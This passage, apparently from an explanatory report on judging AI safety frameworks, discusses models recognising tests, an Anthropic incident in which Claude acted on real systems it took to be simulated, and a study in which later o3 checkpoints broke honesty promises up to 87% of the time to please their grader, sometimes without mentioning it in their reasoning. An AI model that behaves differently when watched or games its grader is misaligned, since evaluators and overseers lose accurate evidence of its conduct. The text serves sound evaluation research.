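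Suppose a tester runs a model 300 times and never sees it deceive anyone. The 3/n rule then puts the upper limit on its rate of deception at 1%. But if the model recognised 270 of those runs as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the limit rises to 10%. If it recognised all 300, the tester has no such evidence.

Anthropic says one limitation of its Risk Report is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra has a similar worry about published alignment test scores, because it is hard to tell whether developers have only taught their models to do well on those tests.

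A model might also behave worse if it believes it is being tested. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that the systems around it were simulated, so it may have thought nobody would get hurt. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote to Congress that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later retreated from that claim. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems, but not whether it would have stopped if it had realised they were real.

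### What a model learns from its training

No established theory explains how a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec affects what a model learns, whereas choosing Rust leads to fewer memory errors because its compiler checks for them. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program, rewards the model by scoring its outputs. A model might learn to keep its promises because it has become honest or because it expects the grader to reward honesty. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty.

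Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to tell them apart. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems. It used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. One of the experiments worked as follows:

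1. The researchers produced two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set, so that the two copies had opposite beliefs about the grader.
3. They gave both copies coding tasks in which the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and finishing the task.
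4. They compared how often each copy broke its promise.

The researchers could have put the same claims in the prompt, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
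| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so chance is very unlikely to explain the change. The later version mostly did what it thought the grader wanted, even though, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

A similar trend appeared with harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. Its behaviour changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more obedient.

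The experiments also included gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. A version trained to cheat on coding tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

These results do not show how often the released version of o3 breaks promises, because OpenAI gives its products safety training. As a side effect, both sets of invented documents made the early version break fewer promises than usual, probably because they drew its attention to honesty.

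Even so, the study shows a serious problem with using documented training procedures as evidence. An assessor who tested the late version while it believed that graders rewarded honesty would see it break only 9% of its promises, and might conclude that it had learned to be honest. A published account of training could even have the same effect as the invented documents if a model learns from it what its graders want. Højmark and colleagues add that further training against bad behaviour might teach such a model only what graders reward in the situations used for that training.

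Reading a model's written reasoning would catch some cases where it acts to please its grader. On tests aimed at this behaviour, two versions of o3 acted to please their graders in 39% to 42% of transcripts, but discussed their graders in only 30% to 32%. In at least 7% of transcripts, therefore, the model acted to please its grader without discussing the grader.

### Evidence that a framework predicts safe behaviour

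A framework predicts safe behaviour if models that meet its conditions misbehave less in real use than models that do not. Developers could test parts of this without waiting for a disaster.

A first step would be to measure how often assessors miss a badly behaved model. A developer would train some models to have a hidden fault, such as sabotaging code in rare circumstances, and mix them with sound ones. Outside assessors would then apply the framework's tests without knowing which were which. If they caught all of 30 faulty models, the upper limit on their miss rate would be about 10%, at 95% confidence. They would also have to pass most of the sound models, since an assessor could catch every faulty one by rejecting everything. As with errors that programmers plant in software, deliberate faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the miss rate for natural faults could be higher.

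To test a training document, a developer could train two copies of a model, only one of them with the document, and repeat the promise experiment on both. If the document worked, the copy trained with it should keep its promises whatever it believed about the grader. Rates of 10% and 9% would be much better evidence of honesty than 87% and 9%. The developer would need to repeat the comparison as training continued, because the difference grew over time in o3.

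Developers could also compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use. If a model deceived people in 2% of real tasks but only 1% of tests, detecting the difference would take about 2,300 examples of each. That is a small sample for a company with millions of users, although the company would need their permission or careful privacy protection. Judging the real examples would be harder, because researchers know the right answer in a test, while a successful deception in real use may leave no obvious sign.

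Finally, a developer could publish a prediction before each release, such as fewer than one serious unauthorised action in every 100,000 tasks, and let an independent group count the actual incidents. A dozen releases would begin to show whether the framework's judgements were accurate. The record would cover only harms common enough to count. Applying it to catastrophes would require assuming that they have the same causes as the smaller failures, which would be false for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do something drastic.
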